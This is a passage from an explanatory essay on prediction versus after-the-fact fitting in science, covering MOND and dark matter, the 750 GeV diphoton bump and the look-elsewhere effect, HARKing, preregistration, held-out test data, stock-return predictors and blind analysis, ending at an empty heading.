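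A revision that only raises the index fails Lakatos's third requirement. It must also imply something else, most likely about the strength of the gravitational waves. Starobinsky's model puts *r* between 0.003 and 0.005. Balkenhol and colleagues expect that experiments in the next decade could measure *r* to within about 0.001, so a null result would be strong evidence against the model but almost none against the class with the adjustable *r*. The Simons Observatory in Chile, which is looking for evidence of inflation, began full operation in November 2026, according to UT Austin's *Now Fully Online, Simons Observatory Begins Probe of Universe’s Birth*.

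### One constant for every galaxy

Stars and gas in the outer parts of spiral galaxies move faster than Newton's law predicts from the visible matter. Their speed should fall with distance from the centre, as the planets' speeds do, but it stays nearly constant. The usual explanation is that each galaxy sits inside a halo of dark matter, which neither emits nor absorbs light. In the standard model of cosmology, dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of all matter.

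In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law instead. Let *g* be the acceleration that Newton's law gives for the visible matter. Where *g* is far below a new constant of nature, *a*, Milgrom's law makes the true acceleration √(*ga*), which is larger. At a distance *R* from a mass *M*, *g* is *GM*/*R*², and a body on a circular orbit with speed *v* has an acceleration of *v*²/*R*. Therefore

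*v*²/*R* = √(*GMa*) / *R*, and so *v*⁴ = *GMa*

The distance cancels, so the speed is the same at every large distance. The best value for *a* is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. A car accelerating at that rate would need more than 7,000 years to reach 100 kilometres an hour. For a galaxy with 6 × 10¹⁰ solar masses of stars and gas, the formula gives about 176 kilometres a second. For the same galaxy, Newton's law gives 92 kilometres a second at 100,000 light years from the centre and 46 at 400,000.

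Milgrom designed the law to keep the speed constant, so constant speeds are accommodation. The value of *a* also comes from galaxies, but once one galaxy has fixed it, it can't be adjusted for the others, just as one pair of slits fixes the wavelength of sodium light for every other experiment. The law then requires a galaxy with a sixteenth of another's mass to rotate half as fast. Brent Tully and Richard Fisher had found in 1977 that brighter galaxies rotate faster, so such a relation was not new, but the law also applies to every point inside a galaxy. A bump in the distribution of starlight should produce a bump in the speeds at the same place, and astronomers see this even in faint galaxies where dark matter ought to dominate.

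Duerr and Wolf are severe critics of MOND, yet they say it is hardly an exaggeration to call it better than standard cosmology at predicting the behaviour of galaxies. In 2024, Tobias Mistele, Stacy McGaugh and colleagues added to the evidence by using the slight bending of light by isolated galaxies to work out orbital speeds much farther from the centre than gas measurements reach. They found no clear decline in speed out to about three million light years, well beyond where dark matter halos should end, and they found the relation between mass and speed that MOND predicts.

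### Where MOND needs rescue

Milgrom made the first adjustment at the start. Some loose clusters of stars in our own galaxy have internal accelerations below *a* but show no sign of extra gravity. He therefore supposed that the pull of the whole galaxy also counts, and that it keeps the total acceleration in the cluster high enough for Newton's law to hold. This conflicts with a principle of general relativity, that a freely falling system behaves internally as if no outside field were there. The rule also implies that a galaxy with massive neighbours should rotate slightly more slowly at its edge than an isolated one. In 2020 Kyu-Hyun Chae and colleagues reported finding this effect. If the result holds up, the revision meets all of Lakatos's requirements except perhaps the first.

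Galaxy clusters are a worse problem. Even with MOND, their visible matter supplies only about half of the gravity that astronomers infer. In 2003 Robert Sanders suggested that neutrinos with a mass of about 2 electronvolts supply the rest. The KATRIN experiment in Germany, which measures electrons from radioactive decay, ruled this out in 2025 by putting the neutrino's mass below 0.45 electronvolts.

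MOND was also not relativistic at first, so it could not describe the bending of light or the expanding universe. In 2004 Jacob Bekenstein published a relativistic version called TeVeS, which adds two kinds of field to Einstein's theory, with three free parameters and a free function. It implied that gravitational waves and light travel at different speeds. In 2017 detectors recorded gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars about 130 million light years away, and a burst of gamma rays arrived within two seconds of the waves. The two speeds therefore agree to about one part in 10¹⁵, which rules out TeVeS.

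MOND had a success and then a failure with the microwave background. Before satellites had measured the peaks in the background's power spectrum well, supporters of MOND calculated how high the second peak should be if there is no dark matter. They were roughly right, and standard cosmology had expected something different. Cosmologists then brought the standard theory into line by raising their estimate of the amount of ordinary matter. Duerr and Wolf point out that other measurements of ordinary matter later moved towards the same value, which suggests that the adjustment was more than a rescue. The third peak is harder for MOND to explain, because without dark matter each peak should be lower than the one before it, and the third is about as high as the second.

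In 2021 Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a successor to TeVeS that fits all the peaks. They turned some of its parameters into functions, which they chose so that gravitational waves travel at the speed of light and the added fields behave like dust on the largest scales, as dark matter does. Their theory keeps the earlier successes, but its agreement with the microwave background comes from making the fields behave like dust. The relativistic versions of MOND have done badly by Lakatos's test. TeVeS predicted something new that turned out to be false, and its successor has not yet predicted anything new that observers have found. Duerr and Wolf note that even David Merritt, a prominent defender of MOND, admits that no relativistic version has made a successful new prediction.

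### What dark matter predicted and what it fitted

Cosmologists worked out the general shape of the microwave background's peaks with dark matter in the early 1990s, before anyone had measured them. The exact heights depend on free parameters, including the density of dark matter, which cosmologists later fitted to the measurements. But there are many more measurements than parameters, and the fitted density has consequences for other observations. The sound waves that produced the peaks should also have left ripples in the distribution of galaxies. These would be strong if all matter were ordinary, but faint if there were five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. Astronomers found faint ripples in 2005. By 2004 the cosmologist James Peebles had listed thirteen ways of measuring the total density of matter, including the bending of light and the masses of galaxy clusters, and they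 gave consistent answers.

Within galaxies, dark matter theory has mostly explained the data after the fact. Astronomers describe each dark matter halo by at least two numbers, its mass and its concentration, and choose them to fit that galaxy's rotation. Simulations limit the choice but leave considerable room. Fitting 100 galaxies this way takes about 200 adjustable numbers, while MOND uses one. Both theories also need an estimate of how much mass goes with a galaxy's light. The close relation between a galaxy's starlight and its rotation speed follows directly from MOND, while supporters of dark matter have to derive it from how galaxies form.

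Around 1999, simulations with dark matter predicted that hundreds of small halos orbit a galaxy like ours. This seemed to be wrong, because astronomers knew of only about a dozen small companion galaxies. Modellers answered that radiation and exploding stars drive the gas out of most small halos, so few of them shine. *Annotated bibliography* (Yetman, 2023) summarises a study of this episode by a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, who found that researchers reached their solution by combining simulated results with real observations. The added hypothesis also implied that some halos should hold very faint galaxies, and surveys have since found dozens.

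Nobody has detected a particle of dark matter. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment, which uses several tonnes of liquid xenon deep underground in South Dakota, reported in 2024 that 280 days of data contained no sign of one. This result is little evidence for or against the core theory, which doesn't specify how strongly the particles interact with ordinary matter.

### Each side calls the other ad hoc

Merritt and the astronomer Pavel Kroupa have argued that physicists invented dark matter to escape a refutation, because observations of galaxies had contradicted the accepted law of gravity. Duerr and Wolf answer that general relativity describes how matter gravitates and does not specify what kinds of matter exist. Neutrinos, too, are invisible matter that physicists once inferred indirectly. Dark matter also has independent tests, as Neptune did, because it should bend light and shape the microwave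 background as well as speed up galaxies.

They concede that dark matter does not fit everything physicists accept, because the Standard Model of particle physics contains no suitable particle. The objection is weaker for the two most popular candidates, axions and the particles of a theory called supersymmetry, because physicists proposed both to solve other problems. This is only a partial answer, since no experiment has found either.

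Duerr and Wolf apply Schindler's test to MOND, asking whether accepted knowledge gives a good reason for the added hypothesis. They find almost no such reason. Nothing in physics suggests a special acceleration, or explains why gravity should behave differently at one. Milgrom's original formula even violates the conservation of momentum by allowing an isolated system to start moving by itself. Bekenstein and Milgrom fixed this in 1984 with a different equation, and later versions have added new fields and free functions. Sanders and McGaugh, who both favour MOND, have called it a largely ad hoc modification. Merritt argues that the 2021 theory shows MOND need be no more contrived than standard cosmology. Duerr and Wolf reply that the theory succeeds only by including something that acts like dark matter.

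That reply seems right about the 2021 theory. Schindler's test is less suited to the original law, because it measures agreement with what physicists already accept, so any new law of gravity will do badly on it. Copernicus's moving Earth would have failed the test in 1543. Duerr and Wolf themselves say that avoiding ad hoc hypotheses is a cautious rule, not a sure guide to truth. Lakatos's test is more useful here. Supporters of dark matter have predicted new facts about the universe as a whole and adjusted the theory for galaxies, while supporters of MOND have done the reverse.

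A better test would use objects that neither theory was adjusted to fit, and pairs of stars in wide orbits around each other may qualify. When the stars are far enough apart, their accelerations fall below *a*, and MOND implies that they should orbit up to about 20 per cent faster than they would under Newton's law. Dark matter can't produce this effect, because there is far too little of it between two stars. Chae reported in 2023 that the stars do move faster. In 2024 Indranil Banik and colleagues, using data from the same satellite, found that Newton's law fits and MOND does not. They chose their pairs differently from Chae and made different allowances for unseen third stars, which also make a pair seem to move too fast.

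## Choosing among many hypotheses after seeing the data

The disagreement over wide pairs of stars is partly about which pairs to count. Scientists make many such choices, and they also choose which hypotheses to test and which results to report. If they make these choices after seeing the data and keep whatever fits best, they can overfit even when the hypothesis has no free parameters.

In a 2011 strip of the web comic *xkcd*, scientists find no link between jelly beans and acne. They then test twenty colours separately and find a link only for green, which a newspaper reports on its front page. The link is significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur no more than one time in twenty if the beans had no effect. The hypothesis that green jelly beans cause acne has no adjustable parameter, but it reached the newspaper because it fitted the data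 best out of twenty hypotheses.

### False alarms and lucky winners

If no colour has any effect, each test has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing. The chance that twenty independent tests all find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. With 100 tests it is over 99 per cent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Each of the twenty colours must then reach the 0.25 per cent level, and the chance of any false alarm falls to 4.9 per cent. Real effects also become harder to detect. In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) call the correction needlessly conservative when the tests are correlated, because twenty correlated tests offer fewer than twenty separate chances of a false alarm.

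The best of many results also tends to overstate the true effect. Suppose a laboratory measures 100 treatments whose true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement has a random error with the same standard deviation. The treatment that comes first will have a measured effect of about 3.5 on average, but a true effect of only about 1.8. It is still a much better choice than a treatment picked at random, whose true effect averages zero, but a second measurement would probably be lower. The first measurement is too high on average because a treatment is more likely to come first if its error is in its favor. Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, gives a general proof.

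### The bump at 750 GeV

In December 2015, physicists at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together, announced that two detectors had recorded slightly more pairs of photons, the particles of light, than expected. When a heavy particle decays into two photons, physicists can calculate its mass from their energies and directions. They therefore count the pairs at each mass and look for a bump on a smoothly falling curve. Both detectors, ATLAS and CMS, recorded a bump near 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. The Standard Model has no particle with that mass, but the bump had disappeared by August 2016.

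In one of its two analyses, ATLAS expected known processes to produce only about seven photon pairs between 720 and 780 GeV. The local significance of a bump measures how rarely random variation would produce an excess at least that large at that one mass. But no theory had picked out 750 GeV beforehand, and a bump at 400 or 1,300 GeV would have attracted the same interest. The global significance therefore measures how rarely random variation would produce a bump at least that improbable anywhere in the search. Physicists call the difference the look-elsewhere effect.

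| Detector | Local significance | Chance at one given mass | Global significance | Chance anywhere in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.9σ | 1 in 21,000 | 2.1σ | 1 in 56 |
| CMS | 3.4σ | 1 in 3,000 | 1.6σ | 1 in 18 |

The significances come from the two teams' 2016 papers. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) describes how the ATLAS team found the global figure. The team simulated many sets of data that contained only known processes and searched each set for the best-fitting bump of any mass from 200 to 2,000 GeV and any width up to a tenth of the mass. About one simulated set in 56 had a bump at least as improbable as the one in the real data.

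The ratio of the two probabilities is the trial factor, which was roughly 370 for ATLAS and 160 for CMS. Simulation takes about ten million runs to check a 5σ result, so Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, derived an approximation that needs only about a hundred:

trial factor ≈ 1 + 1.25 × *N* × *Z*

where *N* is the effective number of separate regions in which a bump could appear and *Z* is the local significance. In their example *N* is 5.6, so a 4σ bump has a trial factor of about 29. The factor grows with *N* because a wider search gives random variation more places to produce a bump. It grows with *Z* because physicists slide the supposed mass to wherever the bump is highest, and so fit it to the noise. The mass is a free parameter here, and the trial factor penalises it much as the Occam factor does.

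*Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) puts typical trial factors at 10 to 100 or higher. It gives a factor of about 1,000 for claims of unusual features in the density variations that inflation is supposed to have produced.

### How wide is "elsewhere"?

The agreement between the detectors was impressive, though neither global figure was. In *What Makes A Discovery*, Hooper (2023) multiplies the ATLAS global probability of 0.018 by the CMS local probability of 0.0003, because ATLAS had already fixed where to look. The product is about 5 in a million. Yet he knew of nobody who was 99.9995 per cent certain that the particle existed, and he recalls that even its keenest supporters put the chances at about 50 per cent.

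Hooper attributes the coincidence to the many thousands of searches physicists have carried out at the collider. With 10,000 opportunities, the chance of at least one such coincidence would be about 5 per cent. His product is also too small, because it leaves out other pairs of results that would have been just as striking, such as a stronger bump at CMS and a weaker one at ATLAS. Including them raises the figure to about 7 in 100,000. Over 10,000 independent searches, the chance of at least one such coincidence would then be about 50 per cent.

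The size of the correction depends on which searches are counted. Grosso and colleagues imagine a graduate student who counts only the masses tested in her own search. The head of a group of searches would count all of that group's work, the leader of the experiment everything done with the detector, and the director of the laboratory every experiment there. A 3σ bump that excites the student may be insignificant after the director's correction. In practice, physicists correct only for the range of the published search and rely on a high significance threshold to allow for the other searches.

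That threshold, 5σ, goes back to an argument that Arthur Rosenfeld made in 1968. Particle physicists were then looking for new particles by inspecting graphs for bumps, and many of the particles they reported later disappeared. Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. A 4σ fluctuation happens about once in 32,000 tries, so physicists should have expected about three a year by chance, along with more than a hundred at 3σ, but only about one every 35 years at 5σ. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5σ.

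### Five hundred explanations

By August 2016 theorists had written about 500 papers on the bump, according to Hooper and to Commissariat's *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (2016). CERN's *ICHEP 2016* (2016) puts the number at over 400. Scientific American's *Hope for a New Particle Fizzles at the LHC* lists proposals including a heavier relative of the Higgs boson, a dark matter particle and the graviton, the hypothetical carrier of gravity.

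On 5 August, at a conference in Chicago, both teams presented new data, nearly four times as much as they had collected in 2015. Neither found a significant excess near 750 GeV. A real particle would have raised the significance above 4σ, according to a physicist quoted in Physics Today's *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data* (2016). *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (Lenzi, 2016) reports that the 2015 excess shrank from 3.9σ to 3.4σ when the team reprocessed the data with improved software. The largest bump in the new CMS data, at 620 GeV, had a local significance of up to 2.7σ but a global significance below 1σ, according to *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2016).

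*After the hangover* (2016), a post on *Résonaances*, a particle physicist's blog, defended the theorists because the measurement was clean and simple, four sets of data seemed to agree, and physicists had waited thirty years for such a clue. The post also said it was "trivial to write down a model fitting the data". That ease helps explain why there were so many papers, but it also means that fitting the data did little to support any of them. The models could all match the bump, and nearly all of them would have been wrong even if the particle had existed.

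The experimenters had never claimed a discovery, so the 5σ rule worked as intended. Fowlie (2021), in his *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, argues that the episode was still a harmful error, of a kind he says happens every year. He thinks physicists read too much into small p-values. Under mild assumptions, someone who starts with even odds and sees a result at the 5 per cent level should still give at least about a 30 per cent probability to there being no effect. For the ATLAS global p-value of 0.018, the same rule gives at least 16 per cent. Few physicists would have given a particle at 750 GeV even odds beforehand, so for most of them the minimum would be higher.

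Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, fitted a formula with two free parameters to the number of papers that followed each of nine surprising results in physics. Using the first 50 days of papers on the 750 GeV bump, Backović forecast a total of 304 ± 34 by 1 September. The formula fitted the existing counts well, but the total reached about 500. Some of the gap may come from different ways of counting, and the forecast assumed no important news would arrive in the meantime.

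### Hypotheses that come after the results

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr warned of HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known", in which researchers find a hypothesis in their results and then write as if they had held it all along. He said that this can "translate Type I errors into theory", where a Type I error is a false alarm. The theorists of 2016 were not HARKing, since everyone knew that the bump came first. Kerr conceded that open theorising after the fact can also build on a false alarm, but he thought that it at least alerts readers that the hypothesis may rest entirely on one result.

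Kerr also wrote that such a hypothesis fails Popper's test of falsifiability, "at least in a narrow, temporal sense". Chen replies that it fails only in that sense, because later data can still refute it. Newton's adjusted theory of sound, for example, could still be refuted.

Mayo discusses a study she takes from the statistician Leslie Kish. In 1952 the sociologist William Sewell tested whether the personalities of Wisconsin farm children were related to how their mothers had fed, weaned and toilet-trained them. Psychoanalysts held that this early training shapes personality. Sewell ran 460 tests, and 18 were significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the roughly 23 expected by chance alone. Eleven of the 18 agreed with the psychoanalysts and seven went the opposite way. Sewell reported all this and concluded that the study gave the psychoanalysts no support. If he had published only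 one of the eleven results and none of the other tests, it would have looked like an ordinary finding.

A researcher can cause the same problem with a single test. Suppose a drug does nothing. The researcher looks at the results for men and women, sees a larger apparent effect in the men, and tests only the men at the 5 per cent level. She would have tested the women if their apparent effect had been larger. She therefore raises a false alarm whenever either apparent effect is large enough to pass the test, which happens 9.75 per cent of the time.

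In 2013 Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths. It can arise even when a researcher isn't hunting for a significant result. She analyses her data in a way that seems sensible, but different data would have made a different analysis seem just as sensible. One of their examples is a 2011 experiment that the psychologist Daryl Bem presented as evidence that people can sense the future. Students guessed which of two curtains on a screen would hide a picture, before a computer had chosen. They were right 53.1 per cent of the time for erotic pictures, which was significantly better than chance, and 49.8 per cent of the time for the others. Gelman and Loken pointed out that Bem could have claimed success just as easily if the students had done well with all the pictures, or only with the non-erotic ones.

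Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn measured the impact of such choices in 2011. They simulated thousands of psychology experiments with no real effect, and counted how often a researcher with some freedom in the analysis could report a result significant at the 5 per cent level.

| What the researcher may do | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Report either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
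| Add ten people to each group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for sex, or report an effect that differs by sex | 11.7% |
| Leave out one of three experimental groups | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

"False-Positive Psychology" also applied these methods to real students and obtained a statistically significant result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made them nearly a year and a half younger.

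### Does the order of events matter?

In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some independent reason for it. Keynes held that this reason gives the hypothesis its extra weight, and that a mere guess gains nothing from being made before the data are seen.

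In *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023), the psychologist Mark Rubin applies a similar view to significance tests. He argues that the risk of a false alarm does not depend on where a hypothesis came from or how good it is. On this view, a test of green jelly beans has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm about green ones, however many other colours the scientists test. The 64 per cent applies to a different claim, that at least one colour causes acne. Rubin accepts that theorising after the fact can lead to bad theories, but he regards that as separate from statistical error.

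This defence works well for a reader who can see the whole search. Someone who knows about all twenty colours can apply the Bonferroni correction, or ask whether anything in green dye could plausibly irritate the skin. It makes no difference to her whether the scientists thought of green before or after the tests. Sewell's readers were in the same position. A strong enough independent reason to believe a hypothesis can even make the count of tests unimportant, as the number on the truck did in the World Trade Center case.

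Rubin's 5 per cent is correct for green beans, but the newspaper's readers are worse off because they hear only about a colour that has passed the test. If jelly beans are harmless, 64 per cent of such studies would still lead to a false newspaper story.

Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, describe a murder case in which the order matters for a similar reason. Police arrest a man who ran from a park where someone had stabbed a drug dealer. He says that he only saw the killing and that the killer was Samoan. About one per cent of the city's people are Pacific Islanders. A DNA report on blood from the scene finds a profile much more common among Samoans than in most other groups. Mortera and Thompson suppose that a guilty man who had not seen the report would have had a 5 per cent chance of naming a Samoan,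 and that one who had seen it would certainly have done so. An honest witness to a killing by a Samoan would have said so either way. The man's story therefore favours honesty over guilt by 20 to 1 if he told it before he knew of the report. If he told it afterwards, it favours neither, because a guilty man could have chosen his story to fit the report.

Scientists can correct for having searched among many hypotheses if they can repeat the search on data known to contain no signal. ATLAS did this with simulated collisions. The CMS Collaboration (2016) reports in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* that it settled its rules for selecting photons before it looked at the part of the data where a bump might appear. Scientists can sometimes use simulated data to test human judgement too. In the 1960s the physicist Lynch wrote a program called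 GAME, which hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. Grosso and colleagues report that its first user picked out two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

Nobody can control errors for most forking paths. Fowlie notes that doing so requires knowing which tests the researchers would have performed in which circumstances, and they have seldom written that down or even thought about it. A complete list of the tests they ran does not help if they ran only one but would have chosen another had the data been different.

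Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, accepts part of this. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting those that come out significant. Rubin argues that it raises the rate of false alarms if we judge the whole procedure, as Mayo does, but not if we judge only the inference as formally stated. For the useless drug, the error rate is 5 per cent under the formal approach and 9.75 per cent for the whole procedure. The higher figure is more useful to a reader because it is how often this researcher would report an effect that does not exist. If she had preregistered, before seeing any results, that she would test only men, both approaches would give 5 per cent.

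## Testing on fresh data and how well it works

Scientists use several methods to try to keep some of the data from influencing a theory, but none works perfectly. They can preregister a study, hold back part of the data, or hide the result from themselves until they finish the analysis.

### Held-out data

A scientist can split her data at random before she starts, build the theory on one part and test it once on the rest. She must settle everything about the theory, including its form and parameter values, before she looks at the held-out part. Errors she fitted in the first part then can't help the theory pass. Cross-validation gives up some of this protection because every measurement is eventually used to choose between models.

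*Why Can't We Hypothesize After the Fact?*, a post on an internet forum, gives a counting argument for testing theories on hidden data instead of simply distrusting complicated ones. Of the infinitely many curves through a set of points, almost all miss the next one, even if one rules out the wildest. Few people can judge exactly how much to penalize a curve for its wiggles, but testing against an unseen point eliminates the bad curves without that judgement. One commenter objected that theories expressed in words resemble computer programs more than polynomials. Simple programs have many equivalent versions, so a theory picked at random from those that fit should usually be simple and predict well. The commenter suspected that people overfit because they search by altering ideas they already have. A held-out test would catch the overfitting under either explanation.

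Held-out data protect less against overfitting the more they are reused. Suppose the data are the records of 1,000 patients, half of whom have a disease, and someone tests 100 rules that guess at random. By luck, the best rule will be right for about 54 per cent of the patients. If the tester then reverses every rule that scored below 50 per cent and takes the majority vote of all 100, the vote will be right for about 60 per cent of those patients, but only 50 per cent of any others. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this method in 2015 as a way to climb the rankings of a machine-learning competition without learning anything.

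Honest researchers seem to do less damage when they reuse test data. For years, people who built image-recognition programs tested them on the same held-out pictures. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues collected new pictures for two of these test sets, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one set and by 11 to 14 on the other. Programs that had done better on the old pictures still did better on the new ones, by a larger margin. If the improvements had come from fitting the old test pictures, they should have shrunk. Recht and his colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder.

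### Preregistration and registered reports

A scientist can preregister a study by placing a dated plan in a public archive before she collects data. The plan should fix the hypothesis, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the statistical analysis. She can still depart from the plan or leave a disappointing result unpublished. A registered report addresses the problem of unpublished results. The journal's reviewers judge the plan before she collects any data, and if they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever she finds, as long as she follows the plan.

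In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The data supported it in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. The 96 per cent figure can't be a fair record of what psychologists test. If every study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which is more than many studies have, only 80 per cent of papers would report success even if every hypothesis were true.

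Scientists may use registered reports for claims they doubt, which could explain some of the gap. More than half of the 71 reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies, and 39 per cent of those succeeded. Of the new studies, 50 per cent succeeded, still far below 96 per cent.

Preregistration has been less effective without a journal's promise to publish. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies that *Psychological Science* published between 2015 and 2017 against their plans. Only two had followed the plan completely, one had disclosed every departure from it, and nine had departed from it without disclosing anything. In 2023, Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 459 preregistered psychology studies with their plans. About half omitted a planned hypothesis, and more than half added an unplanned one. The added hypotheses were no more likely to be significant than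 the planned ones, so the changes do not look like attempts to get significant results.

In 2024 van den Akker's group also matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that had no plan. The preregistered studies had more participants but reported positive results just as often. So registered reports probably have fewer positive results largely because journals promise to publish them whatever the results. Even when nobody enforces a plan, readers can compare it with the paper and see which tests were added later.

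### Stock-market predictors

When a theory is about something that continues, fresh data accumulate as time passes. Since the 1970s financial economists have published well over a hundred predictors of share prices. Each is a fact about companies, such as how fast they are expanding, that has been associated with higher or lower returns in the past. To test one, economists rank companies by it, then calculate the profit from buying the shares at one end of the ranking and betting against those at the other.

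David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tracked 97 predictors of stock returns beyond the years that the original studies covered. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016) they found that profits were 26 per cent lower after the original data ended, and 58 per cent lower after publication. Overfitting explains at most the 26 per cent drop. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors who read the research and traded on it. A theory can therefore do badly on fresh data because the world has changed, even if it was right about the old data.

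Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested whether the economists' reasoning had helped. They compared 173 published predictors with ratios chosen without economic reasoning. A computer generated 29,000 ratios by combining about 240 items from company accounts. For each published predictor, they selected the ratios whose profits were more than twice their standard error over the years the original study covered. They then scaled every strategy to earn 1 per cent a month in those years. Afterwards, the published predictors kept 52 per cent of their profits and the selected ratios kept 50 per cent.

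If none of the 29,000 ratios had predicted anything, about 1,300 would have passed this test by luck, and their later profits would have averaged zero. Since half the profit survived, many of the mined ratios had real predictive power. Mining also turned up much the same predictors as the economists' research. The ratios that worked best between 1963 and 1980 involved investment, share issues, debt and inventories, which economists wrote about only decades later.

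In their published papers, the economists attributed about 20 per cent of their predictors to rewards for taking risk and 61 per cent to mistakes by investors. The risk-based predictors did no better than the data-mined ones, and if anything did worse, even though they ought to last longest because investors have no reason to stop demanding the reward. An earlier version of the research, *Peer-Reviewed Theory Does Not Help Predict the Cross-section of Stock Returns*, reports that the risk-based predictors lost 65 per cent of their profits after publication, while the other published predictors lost 50 per cent.

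These results are evidence against the idea that a theoretical explanation protects against overfitting, at least in this field between 1973 and 2016. They are weaker evidence about prediction versus accommodation, because the economists, like the computer, had mostly chosen predictors that already fitted the data. The comparison has no group of predictors that were announced before anyone looked at the data.

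### When it pays to look first

In 2025, Chen built a model to compare announcing a theory before seeing the data with constructing it afterwards. The philosopher Patrick Maher and others had argued earlier that announcing first reveals who has a reliable method. Chen accepts this but adds that constructing a theory afterwards also has a benefit, because theorists improve their ideas by looking at data.

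The model has 100 possible ideas. Each has a true quality, and the data give a measured quality, which is the true quality plus an error. Half the theorists are good and half are bad, and nobody can tell which is which. Without any data, good theorists can rule out all but the best two ideas, while bad theorists cannot tell the ideas apart. A theorist who must announce an idea before seeing the data picks at random from those she has not ruled out. One who may see the data first picks the remaining idea with the highest measured quality. Readers notice an idea only if its measured quality is above 2.

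Chen first chose a case in which the data are poor. The true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the errors a standard deviation of 1. The chance that readers notice an idea is then roughly as follows:

| | Good theorist | Bad theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Announces first | 21% | 4% |
| Looks first | 37% | 98% |

When everyone announces first, about 85 per cent of the ideas that readers notice come from good theorists. When everyone looks first, that share falls to a little over a quarter, because a bad theorist searches all 100 ideas and nearly always finds one with a large lucky error. The average true quality of the noticed ideas is also about 30 per cent lower than when everyone announces first.

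Chen splits the difference between the two arrangements into two effects. Darwinian learning is the gain from weeding out bad theorists. It equals the rise in the share of good theorists multiplied by how much better their ideas are, about 0.4 here. Statistical learning is the improvement in each theorist's ideas from seeing the data, less than 0.1 here. Looking at the data first is better whenever statistical learning is larger.

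Looking at the data first does better when theorists are more alike or the data are better. With the same poor data, the two arrangements do equally well if good theorists can rule out only the worst 75 ideas, and looking first does better if they can rule out fewer. With the original theorists, looking first does better once the standard deviation of measured quality reaches about 1.75. That standard deviation is 1.1 in the poor-data case, and Chen cites estimates of about 3 for research on share returns. Larger samples raise it because they make real effects stand out further from the errors.

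Chen concludes that economists should usually look at the data first, and even that they should not follow plans written in advance. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that readers want the best idea and do not mind that its measured quality is too high. An investor choosing among strategies may be in that position, but a doctor weighing a drug's benefit against its side effects needs to know the size of the benefit. Chen also assumes that somebody will eventually test the idea on later data, and says that the analysis is worthless otherwise.

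The model leaves out a compromise, which is to look at some of the data, form a theory and test it on the rest. The theorist would learn less from the smaller sample, but a bad theorist's lucky find would usually fail on the remaining data. The case for looking at all the data first is strongest when the data are too scarce to divide and good theorists are rare or not much better than the others. Chen takes the stock-market results as a sign that good theorists are rare in that field.

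### Blind analysis

Physicists often can't write a complete plan in advance, because they learn how their apparatus behaves only by studying the data. Instead, they can hide the answer from themselves while they work. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His result depended on an angle in the apparatus, which he asked his machinist to make about 340 degrees. He measured the angle exactly only after he had finished everything else. Until then he could not tell whether a correction would move his result towards the accepted value or away from it.

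Richard Feynman explained in a 1974 speech why this matters. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later measurements rose gradually instead of jumping to the right value. Feynman thought that physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a mistake until they found one, while those who got a number close to his looked less hard.

Some teams hide the part of the data where a signal might appear, as CMS did in its search for pairs of photons. Others shift the result by a secret amount. At Fermilab, physicists measured the magnetism of the muon, a particle like the electron but 207 times heavier, by timing how fast its spin axis turns in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set the clock wrong by up to 25 parts per million and kept the setting secret until the team finished its analysis. The team was investigating a disagreement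 with theory of only about two parts per million.

Blinding removes the temptation to stop checking when the result looks right, but the analysis can still contain mistakes. A team that finds an error after seeing the result must either publish a result it knows is wrong or make a correction that is no longer blind. Blinding also cannot hide results that other people have already published.

### The muon's magnetic moment

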